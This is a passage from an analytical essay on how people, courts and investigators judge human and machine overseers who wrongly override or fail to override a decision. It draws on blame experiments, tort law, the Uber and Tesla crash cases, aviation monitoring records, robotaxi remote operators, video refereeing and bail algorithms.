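The repairman can defend either choice, by saying that he saved four people if he switches the train or that he refused to kill anyone if he leaves it alone. Malle and Scheutz observe that people were reluctant to call any of the decisions wrong, partly because the story supplies reasons for each. An overseer who steers out of a clear lane into a pedestrian, or who lets a car hit a man beside an empty lane, has no such defense because the error spares nobody. No average in the table above is higher than 62, whereas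 human overseers in the shared-car stories scored at least 70 for either plain error.

Someone who blames the repairman for switching the train may object to trading one life for four, not to intervening itself. A bad intervention involves no such trade, so the extra 16 to 31 points that the repairman got for acting in the mine stories can't be applied to an overseer who overrides a sound decision. Zhang and colleagues mention a related criticism by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and others, that the usual dilemmas vary neither the consequences of acting nor the rules that apply, so researchers can't separate a concern for either from a simple preference for doing nothing.

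The mine scenario has no primary decision-maker either. The train is out of control because its brakes and steering have failed, so the repairman doesn't overrule anyone and has no one to share the blame with. He also knows exactly what will happen on each track. Real overseers mostly go wrong because they misread the situation, and their blame then depends largely on whether they should have known better.

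Komatsu and colleagues came closer to testing a missed intervention when they separately analyzed participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. These participants blamed the robot nearly 17 points more than the human. For them, the failure to act was more like a mistake, although they had called opening the chute permissible, not required. If the result held for overseers, people would blame a machine more than a human for a missed intervention. But in the shared-control cars, people blamed the machine less than the human when both had erred, so the result may hold only for machines without a human partner.

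For a human overseer, the evidence suggests a modest penalty for overriding, perhaps 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The penalty should be smaller where everyone understands that the overseer's job is to step in. For a machine overseer, the experiments conflict even on which error people judge more harshly. A better test would use the two careless safety drivers, Nora, who steered into a man in the next lane, and Tom, who let his car hit the man in front of it. Both had working brakes and the same warning, and neither can claim to have saved anyone. Researchers could tell some participants that a person was responsible for watching the road and others that a machine was. A third group could read about a passenger who could have reached the wheel but had never agreed to watch.

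## Courts, mock jurors and public opinion on accepting or overriding a machine

Courts have to decide whether a person who failed to act had a duty to protect the victim, a question the experiments mostly leave out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) is the standard American summary of the case law on civil wrongs. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it, and many courts follow it although it isn't binding.

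### What the law expects of strangers and overseers

Under Section 314 of the Restatement, knowing that someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to help. In one illustration, a bystander sees a blind man about to step in front of a car and could stop him with a word or a touch. The bystander owes him no compensation for doing nothing, but would be liable for carelessly pulling him into the path of a different car, as for any other careless act. Many states have Good Samaritan laws that excuse some rescuers from liability for ordinary carelessness, but the basic rule still treats a stranger's bad intervention far more severely than a missed one. The back-seat passenger who could have reached the wheel of Tom's car is a stranger in this sense.

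Section 324A covers anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a client with a service that he should recognize as necessary to protect a third party. If he is careless and the third party is physically hurt, he is liable when his carelessness increased the risk, when he had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party, or when the client or the third party relied on him. Careless omissions count as well as careless acts.

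The first of those grounds, increased risk, depends on what the risk is compared with. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the Institute's later version, compares it with the risk that would have existed without the undertaking. This is close to Kamm's question about what the victim would have had without the agent's help, and it has a similar result. A wrongful override adds a risk, but a monitor who catches half of a driver's errors and carelessly misses the rest leaves nobody at greater risk than if there were no monitor, so this ground alone would not make him liable for the misses.

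The other two grounds remove most of the difference between Tom's liability and Nora's. Tom's employer owed pedestrians reasonable care when it tested its cars, and it gave Tom part of that duty to carry out. It also relied on him when it sent the car out. Either fact would support a claim against Tom for not looking up, just as Nora would be liable for steering without looking. The man on the road (or his family) could bring the claim, even though Tom had made his promise only to the company. A court might not need Section 324A, since it could treat someone in the driver's seat as the driver, with a driver's ordinary duties.

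To decide whether an overseer breached a duty, a court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. The test is the same for a bad intervention and a missed one. The court makes some allowance for sudden emergencies, so an overseer with one second to react may escape liability for swerving the wrong way or for not swerving at all.

A machine can't owe anyone a duty, so people hurt by a machine overseer sue its maker, usually claiming that the product was defective. Under the Institute's later rules on products, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The same test applies to a brake that stops the car for no reason and to one that fails to stop for a pedestrian.

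### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, alone in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

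The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. For most of this time it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

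The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the human driver took over. The company told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert Vasquez when this pause began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limits Uber had set, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked only after the impact.

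Removing the one-second pause, the best-known detail of the crash, would have achieved little by itself because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. At that rate, braking throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency brake would probably have done much more. Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming perfect sensors. The brake avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat of each test car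 to watch the software.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before the car hit her.

The driver had a real chance to save Herzberg. The road had street lighting, and investigators found that nothing would have blocked the driver's view. According to the Tempe police, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g. At that rate, a driver going 45 mph who took a second and a half to react would have needed about 170 feet to stop, and the car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or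 made it less severe. The crash was therefore a missed intervention by a driver who had time to act, unlike the stories in which people blamed a car's owner who had no time to take over.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and fired nine of them, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors.

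These findings are about causes and don't establish legal fault. Federal law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

### Who answered for it in court

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The conviction may become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Contrary to the investigators' account, her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone.

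At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady argued that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez's lawyer replied that a crash was certain once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. Many participants reasoned as Brady did when they judged Robyn, the distracted driver who had agreed to supervise her car.

Both arguments depend on how much Uber relied on Vasquez. With the Volvo's automatic braking switched off and the passenger seat empty, preventing a crash depended almost entirely on her attention. That reliance strengthens the case that she owed Herzberg protection, but it is also the best reason for blaming Uber. The criminal case partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone because only the human operator faced charges, but Vasquez had more control over the outcome than the term suggests. She pleaded guilty, so no jury compared her fault with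 Uber's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami did make such a comparison in August 2025. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee's Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

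The crash looks like a missed intervention, because Autopilot was on and McGee was supposed to be supervising it. Tesla argues that McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If so, he was careless both in overriding the machine's control of the speed and in failing to notice where the car was going.

The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla's total was $243 million. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times the full $129 million, which would leave the $200 million award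 unchanged.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla maintains that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs responded in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that defects in the car led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Outside groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, which argues that punitive damages make no sense against a company when the jury held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*,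 2026).

Awad and Levine predicted that juries would be lenient toward the machine when both drivers had erred. The jury's division of fault fits that prediction, since it put two-thirds on the human. This split is more uneven than the one in their first study, where a self-driving car with a human overseer would get 44 percent if the two ratings were shares of a fixed total, which they are not. But the $200 million in punitive damages against the machine's maker was not lenient.

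The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had misled its customers, an issue that none of the stories about Hank included. Some of the punishment may therefore be for how the company described Autopilot and not for the software's failure to stop. There is also no matching trial in which a human co-driver made Autopilot's mistake, so nobody can tell whether 33 percent is less than a human would have received.

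Cases that reach a verdict are also unrepresentative. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023. Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). If a company settles the cases it expects to lose, its trial record will make juries look more lenient than they are. *Benavides* shows that a jury can punish a manufacturer heavily even when it blames the driver more, but it is little evidence of what juries do on average.

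### Physicians who accept or reject advice

In hospitals and courtrooms, a machine often recommends something and a professional decides. If the recommendation counts as the primary decision, the professional is the overseer. Rejecting good advice is then a bad intervention, and accepting bad advice is a missed one. In cars, whether a person overrides the machine and what action the person takes usually go together. Experiments on advice can separate them, because a professional who accepts advice and one who rejects it may both take the same action.

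Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had roughly 2,000 American adults act as jurors. Each read about a physician who received an AI system's advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four versions.

Participants judged the physician more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice than for accepting it when the AI had recommended standard care, so the bad intervention drew more blame than the missed one. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the physician in the way that accepting standard advice had, and neither error clearly drew more blame.

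Participants seem to have given weight both to standard care and to the machine's recommendation. If they had only disliked seeing a physician override a machine, they would have been harsher on rejection whether the advice was standard or unusual. If they had only cared about standard care, they would have been more lenient towards a physician who rejected unusual advice. A physician who rejects standard advice departs from both normal practice and the machine's recommendation, whereas one who receives unusual advice has to depart from one or the other.

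### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) again asked participants to act as jurors. They read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. In some versions an AI system had also found nothing, and in others it had correctly flagged the problem but the radiologist had disagreed.

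The bad intervention here is disagreeing with an AI that was right, and the missed intervention is agreeing with one that was wrong. Participants blamed the radiologist more for the bad intervention. In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with about half when the AI had missed it too. The difference was smaller for cancer but in the same direction. An AI that agreed with the radiologist did not clearly protect them, since they fared about as well without any AI.

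In every version, the radiologist wrongly reported a scan as clear, so a preference for inaction can't explain the extra blame. A penalty for overriding a machine may not explain it either. If an AI found the bleed, that is evidence the bleed was visible, which makes it more likely that the radiologist was careless. A colleague's correct reading might have had the same effect.

Another result supports this explanation. Telling some participants how often the AI's flags were wrong made them less ready to hold the radiologist liable for dismissing the flag, at least for the brain bleed. If half of a system's flags are mistaken, a flag is much weaker evidence of what a careful radiologist should have seen.

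### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves. If a defendant reoffends after release, a judge who released them against an algorithm's advice has to explain away the recorded risk score, whereas a judge who followed the advice can point to the score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would blame the two judges differently.

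In the story, a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In one version, an algorithm recommended probation and the judge agreed, which makes the release a missed intervention. In another, the algorithm recommended prison and the judge disagreed, which makes the release a bad intervention. Other versions replaced the algorithm with a probation officer, used both, or had the judge decide alone.

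The first study pooled two American samples with 2,765 participants. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm about 9 points more than a judge who decided alone, and a judge who disagreed with it about 6 points more. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing was not statistically reliable, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. A second study, with 1,423 participants, found smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

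Participants disagreed more than these averages suggest. In the second study, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 percent more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than people with the least trust did. Participants who thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up his duty to use his own judgment tended to blame him more. Ozer and colleagues estimated that this belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, though they warn that such estimates are fragile.

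| Study | Bad intervention | Missed intervention | Which drew more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues, standard advice | Physician rejects it and gives an unusual dose | Physician accepts it and gives the standard dose | Bad intervention |
| Tobia and colleagues, unusual advice | Physician rejects it and gives the standard dose | Physician accepts it and gives an unusual dose | Neither clearly |
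| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologist dismisses the AI's correct flag | Radiologist and AI both find nothing | Bad intervention |
| Ozer and colleagues | Judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would imprison | Judge and algorithm both favour release | Neither clearly |

The judge and the radiologist each make the same decision in both versions, but only the radiologist received clearly more blame for the bad intervention. A likely reason is that a careful person can find a bleed on a scan, but nobody can see whether a defendant will drive drunk again, so the algorithm being right is weaker evidence that the judge was careless. This is consistent with the shared-control car cases, where overriding a partner who was right seemed to add nothing to the blame for steering into the man.

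Officials may still act as though advice protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright thinks the judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. The survey suggests that the public would not blame them less, but judges may worry more about a newspaper or an election opponent than about the average respondent.

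The survey also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a judge imprisons someone who would have stayed sober. Ozer and colleagues could not include it because nobody can find out what a prisoner would have done if released. For the same reason, a wrongful imprisonment of this kind usually goes unnoticed in real courts, whether the judge followed the algorithm or overrode it, while a fatal crash can expose a wrongful release.

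## The record of human overseers

Records of overseers at work also tend to show one error better than the other. Aviation investigators have carefully counted missed interventions but have no matching count of bad ones. The reported incidents involving remote staff for driverless taxis are mostly bad interventions, in which someone gave a wrong instruction or took control and hit something. Which error gets recorded depends partly on what would have happened if the overseer had done nothing.

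### What a monitoring pilot does

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The captain and the first officer, or co-pilot, commonly swap these jobs from one flight to the next. The monitoring pilot cross-checks the instruments, makes standard callouts and works through the critical checklists with the flying pilot. Airlines also set points on the approach to landing, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If they aren't, the flying pilot should abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. If the flying pilot carries on, the monitoring pilot should challenge the decision. First officers also have to monitor the captain's decisions, since the captain has the final say.

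A monitoring pilot can step in by speaking or by taking the controls, whereas Hank's software could only take over. If the pilot steps in needlessly, a remark takes only a few seconds of attention, but a takeover gives the aircraft to someone who wasn't flying it a moment before. An airline can encourage its pilots to speak up without encouraging them to take over.

### Seventy failures to monitor or challenge

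The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which the board had carried out a major investigation and named the crew's conduct as a cause or a contributing factor. Of the 302 errors it identifies from the investigation files, 232 were primary errors, such as skipping a checklist or continuing a bad approach, and 70 were failures by another crew member to monitor or challenge a primary error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents.

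Of the 70 errors that went unchallenged, the board had named 53 as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 accidents, a failure to challenge followed the last error that the board considered a cause, and a challenge at that point was often the crew's final chance to avoid the crash. Yet the board included that failure in its statement of probable cause in only 8 of the 19. Investigators were apparently more willing to name the pilot who made an error than the one who let it pass, much as players in the fining game were slightly more lenient towards those who had failed to help.

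Monitoring pilots let some kinds of error pass far more often than others. The last column is calculated from the board's figures.

| Type of primary error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as checklists and callouts | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 | 68% |
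| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Operating the aircraft's systems | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Managing the crew and other resources | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Navigation | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All types | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums because the files did not always show whether anyone had challenged an error, and because the researchers linked each failure to only one error, even when it covered several similar ones.

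The NTSB attributes the contrast between procedures and decisions to how easy each is to dispute. A pilot who forgets to switch something on can't argue when a colleague points it out. When a captain decides to continue an approach, the first officer has to judge whether that decision is wrong and when to say so, and may worry that the captain will take it as a challenge to his authority. In one accident, a captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance from the airport, and his first officer did not voice his concern soon enough.

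The board also argues that omissions are harder to catch than wrong actions, because nothing happens to draw attention to them and there is no obvious moment to speak up. Its totals give this only weak support. Monitoring pilots failed to challenge 32 percent of omissions (39 of 123) and 28 percent of wrong actions (31 of 109). The argument may hold better for tactical decisions, where 20 of the 28 unchallenged errors were omissions, typically a captain's failure to go around.

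First officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring errors. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, but the board declined to draw a conclusion from this difference. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position. The board could not tell whether a monitoring pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and kept quiet, so the count of 70 combines two failings that would also be distinct in a safety driver.

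### Why there is no matching count of bad interventions

The figure of 31 accidents in 37 is weak evidence of how often monitoring fails. If every dangerous error that monitoring pilots missed ended in a crash, all the resulting crashes would involve a monitoring failure, whether the pilots caught 99 of every 100 errors or only half. To find the miss rate, investigators would also have to count the errors that monitoring pilots caught on flights that landed safely.

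A second count has the same limitation. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, cite an International Civil Aviation Organization review of 24 accidents involving controlled flight towards terrain. The review found that the crew had not monitored properly in half of them.

The 1994 study had no separate category for bad interventions. It sorted errors into nine types, and the only one reserved for overseers was failing to monitor or challenge. If a pilot wrongly seized the controls, that would have been counted as a primary error, under aircraft handling or tactical decisions. The study therefore shows that missed interventions were common in serious accidents, but it can't show that they outnumbered bad ones.

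The board made some recommendations to prevent primary errors, such as improving the checklists crews use while taxiing, and others to encourage pilots to intervene. It wanted every large airline to train crews to work together and to have them practise challenging errors in a simulator. Because the pilot flying might make no errors during an exercise, the board suggested telling him to make one deliberately. It acknowledged that this might teach bad habits but thought the practice was worth the risk. It wanted captains to gain experience of being challenged as well as of challenging others.

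The board thought that first officers should speak up more, but that isn't evidence that it considered a missed intervention morally worse than a bad one. A needless challenge usually does no harm, while silence can let an aircraft crash, so someone who weighed a death from either error equally would give the same advice. Taking the controls is a better test of how someone weighs the two errors, because doing it wrongly can also kill everyone on board.

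### A captain takes over at Tamanrasset

On 6 March 2003, an Air Algérie Boeing 737 took off from Tamanrasset in southern Algeria with 103 people on board. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. Algeria's National Commission of Inquiry, in its *Report on the accident on 6 March 2003 at Tamanrasset*, reconstructed what happened from the voice and flight recorders.

The captain had arrived late, and the co-pilot had prepared the flight alone. She began to brief him on the take-off speeds, but he interrupted her. They never discussed what they would do if something went wrong during take-off, although the airline's procedures required it. She had flown this type of aircraft for about 1,290 hours to his 1,090, but he had twice as many flying hours overall.

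About five seconds after the nose lifted, she asked him to retract the landing gear. At that moment, part of the left engine's turbine broke up.

| Seconds after the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The recorder picks up a sharp thump. The aircraft is 78 feet up at 158 knots |
| 3 | The aircraft has swung 10 degrees to the left, and the co-pilot asks what is going on |
| 8 | The captain begins telling the co-pilot to let go of the controls |
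| About 11 | She offers to retract the landing gear, and he doesn't respond |
| 12 | She tells the control tower that they have a small problem |
| 14 | A device shakes the control column to warn that the wings are close to losing lift. The aircraft is at its highest point, 398 feet, and has slowed to 134 knots |
| 18 | A recorded voice warns that the aircraft is sinking |
| 23 | The voice repeats its warning at 335 feet and 126 knots, and the recording stops soon afterwards |

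The aircraft stalled, hit the ground and caught fire. One passenger survived.

A Boeing 737 can climb on one engine, but only slowly. The airline's procedure was to retract the landing gear, which creates a lot of drag, and lower the nose enough to hold a safe speed of 150 knots. That would have required a nose angle of about 12 degrees, but the nose stayed at about 18, an angle suited to two working engines. The gear also stayed down throughout, which by the commission's calculations reduced the best possible climb at the safe speed from about 450 feet per minute to 150.

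The commission named three probable causes: the loss of the engine, the failure to retract the gear and the captain's decision to take over before he had clearly identified the problem. It noted that the aircraft's swing to the left was already under control when he took over, but could not establish why he had done so. He may have seen or imagined that the pilot flying was struggling, or he may have thought that an emergency was the captain's responsibility.

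This is close to a bad intervention, since a monitoring pilot took the controls from a colleague who had dealt with the most urgent effect of the failure, but it isn't certain she would have saved the aircraft. The nose had been steeply raised since the start of the climb, so she had apparently not lowered it in the eight seconds before he took over. According to the performance calculations, the right engine also lost a good deal of thrust a few seconds after the left one. The commission did not claim that the aircraft would have survived if she had kept the controls.

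The takeover did harm largely because it disrupted the division of work. The captain had to take over flying the aircraft while diagnosing a failure. Pilots who repeated the take-off with an engine failure in a simulator found it hard to take over the controls during the climb, particularly after a pause resembling a handover. The co-pilot had become the monitoring pilot without any agreement about what she should do, and she did not call out the falling speed, which was now her job.

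The same accident also includes a missed intervention. The captain let the speed drop and the new overseer didn't challenge him, although her offer to retract the gear would have helped if he had accepted it. He kept telling her to let go until the recording ended, so she had reason to think he wanted no interference. A study that counted only failures to monitor would list her silence about the speed as the overseer's error and omit the takeover that led to it.

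Algeria's National Commission of Inquiry asked airlines to train crews to respect handover procedures and the division of tasks. It did not recommend that captains take over less often. It named the takeover as a probable cause of the crash, but stated that its investigation was not meant to apportion blame. The finding therefore leaves open whether the captain deserved more blame for acting than he would have for doing nothing while the co-pilot lost control.

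### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Unlike a monitoring pilot or the safety driver in Tempe, a remote worker who assists driverless taxis doesn't have to watch one vehicle all the time. The car drives itself and sends a request for help when its software has low confidence in what to do. Some workers only answer questions, while others can drive the car remotely.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the clearest confirmed case of a wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

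The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went past. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed it. Nobody was hurt, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car had made the right decision and a human overseer reversed it. If a child had been injured, this would have been a bad intervention. In the stories about Hank, however, the software overrode a driver who had already made up his mind. Here the car had stopped and requested help from the worker because it was uncertain, and staying put was only its provisional choice.

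Under that arrangement, the car stays where it is if nobody answers, so a remote worker can cause harm mainly by telling it to go. When a monitoring pilot says nothing, the aircraft continues on its course, which is why silence is so prominent in the 1994 study. Because wrongly telling the car to go could kill a child, while wrongly telling it to wait holds up traffic for a minute, the remote worker should answer "No" only if she is nearly certain, even if she thinks a death caused by acting is no worse than one caused by failing to act.

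The worker's mistake explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a software defect that made cars stopped or stopping for a bus set off again before it had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one by a car that moved off while a pupil was crossing. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the software update had fixed the defect, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

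The five human drivers who passed the same bus that morning had no overseer, and all of them broke the law. So the incident is poor evidence that remote workers make driverless cars more dangerous than ordinary ones. It shows that a human overseer can make a particular decision worse, and that a company needs to test more than its software.

### When the remote worker drives

Tesla's remote operators have crashed cars that had stopped safely. Electrek (2026) describes two crashes in Austin that became public when Tesla stopped withholding its accounts of them. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade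 at 9 mph.

The second car had already stopped when the operator took over, according to a copy of the official filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The filing records property damage but no reported injuries. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers.

These crashes don't fit clearly into either category of error. In each, the car was safe standing still, and the operator's intervention caused a collision. But the car could not stay there for ever, and there was good reason to move it. The mistake was more in how the operator drove than in the decision to intervene.

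Once the remote operator was driving, the safety monitor on board was the only person in the car who could have overseen the operator. Whether each crash also involved a missed intervention depends on whether the monitor could have stopped the car in time. The experiments on manual modes suggest that people might blame the monitor even if the monitor couldn't have.

A third crash under remote control followed in Houston in 2026. Electrek counts 22 separate incidents that Tesla has reported for its automated driving system, so remote operators were driving in about one in seven. That is probably more than their share of the driving, since they take over only for short stretches. But they get the situations the software can't handle, so this doesn't show that they drive worse than the software. A fair comparison would need the number of times remote operators moved a stuck car without hitting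 anything.

Regulators and legislators have started to examine driverless-car companies' remote staff as well as their software. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how the companies use these workers.

### Football's "clear and obvious" standard

Football's rules on video review let some bad decisions stand to reduce the risk of overriding sound ones. A video assistant referee watches replays and can advise the referee on the pitch to reconsider goals, penalties, straight red cards and cases of mistaken identity. Under the Laws of the Game, the video referee should step in only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed. The referee on the pitch makes the final decision.

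A video referee who takes "clear and obvious" to mean at least 90 percent certain is treating one wrongful override as equal to nine wrong decisions left alone, according to the formula for an overseer who weighs the two errors differently. The laws of football don't specify a percentage, but any threshold well above 50 percent gives extra weight to wrongful overrides.

This reduces accuracy. If the video referee considers each of 100 penalty decisions 70 percent likely to be wrong, the standard requires him to leave them all alone, and about 70 wrong decisions stand. Reversing them all would correct those 70 but make about 30 right decisions wrong.

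The standard also changes what counts as an error by the overseer. A Premier League panel reviews major incidents to judge whether the video referee should have intervened, so it can identify both missed and wrongful interventions. But by that standard, leaving a doubtful penalty alone isn't a missed intervention, even if the penalty was wrong. In the example, the video referee leaves 70 wrong decisions standing, and the panel could record no misses. To find out whether its threshold was too high, a league would have to count every wrong decision that survived, including those that were not obvious.

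Football prefers to let decisions stand for practical reasons: reviews interrupt the match, and players are less likely to respect a referee whom a video referee corrects every few minutes. Neither reason implies that a wrongful override is worse than a missed intervention. A tally of errors would not settle that question either. Four missed interventions for every wrongful one in a season could mean that video referees were too cautious, that the threshold for intervening was high, or that referees on the pitch made many clear mistakes. The tally would help the league train its officials, but the league would still have to decide how much each kind of error matters.

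### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges have no comparable standard for departing from a recommendation. Many American courts give them an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and leave them free to disagree. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

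This is stronger evidence about bad interventions than the crash reports, because it compares the overseers' decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. It suggests that most of these judges should override less often. This holds even if a wrongful override is no worse in itself than letting a bad decision stand, because a judge whose overrides are no better than chance is giving up a useful prediction without good reason.

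The finding doesn't support a ban on overrides, because a ban would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found signs that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to dramatic events. A court could let judges override only when they can point to such information. That would be a stricter standard than they face now, but unlike football's, it would depend on what the overseer knows that the primary decision-maker doesn't, as well as on how sure the overseer feels.

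## The record of machine monitors and how their thresholds are set

A judge can reject a risk score without saying how sure she is that it is wrong, but engineers who build an automatic brake have to write a rule for when it overrides the driver. Any such rule amounts to a threshold, a probability of driver error above which the brake acts.

### The rule for intervening

The threshold for Nora and Tom, the two careless safety drivers, depended on *w*, the extra weight on a death caused by overriding. For monitors in general, let *B* be the cost of overriding a sound decision and *M* the cost of letting a wrong one stand. If *p* is the probability that the primary decision is wrong, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B* and doing nothing has one of *p* × *M*. Overriding is the cheaper choice when:

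*p* > *B*/(*B* + *M*)

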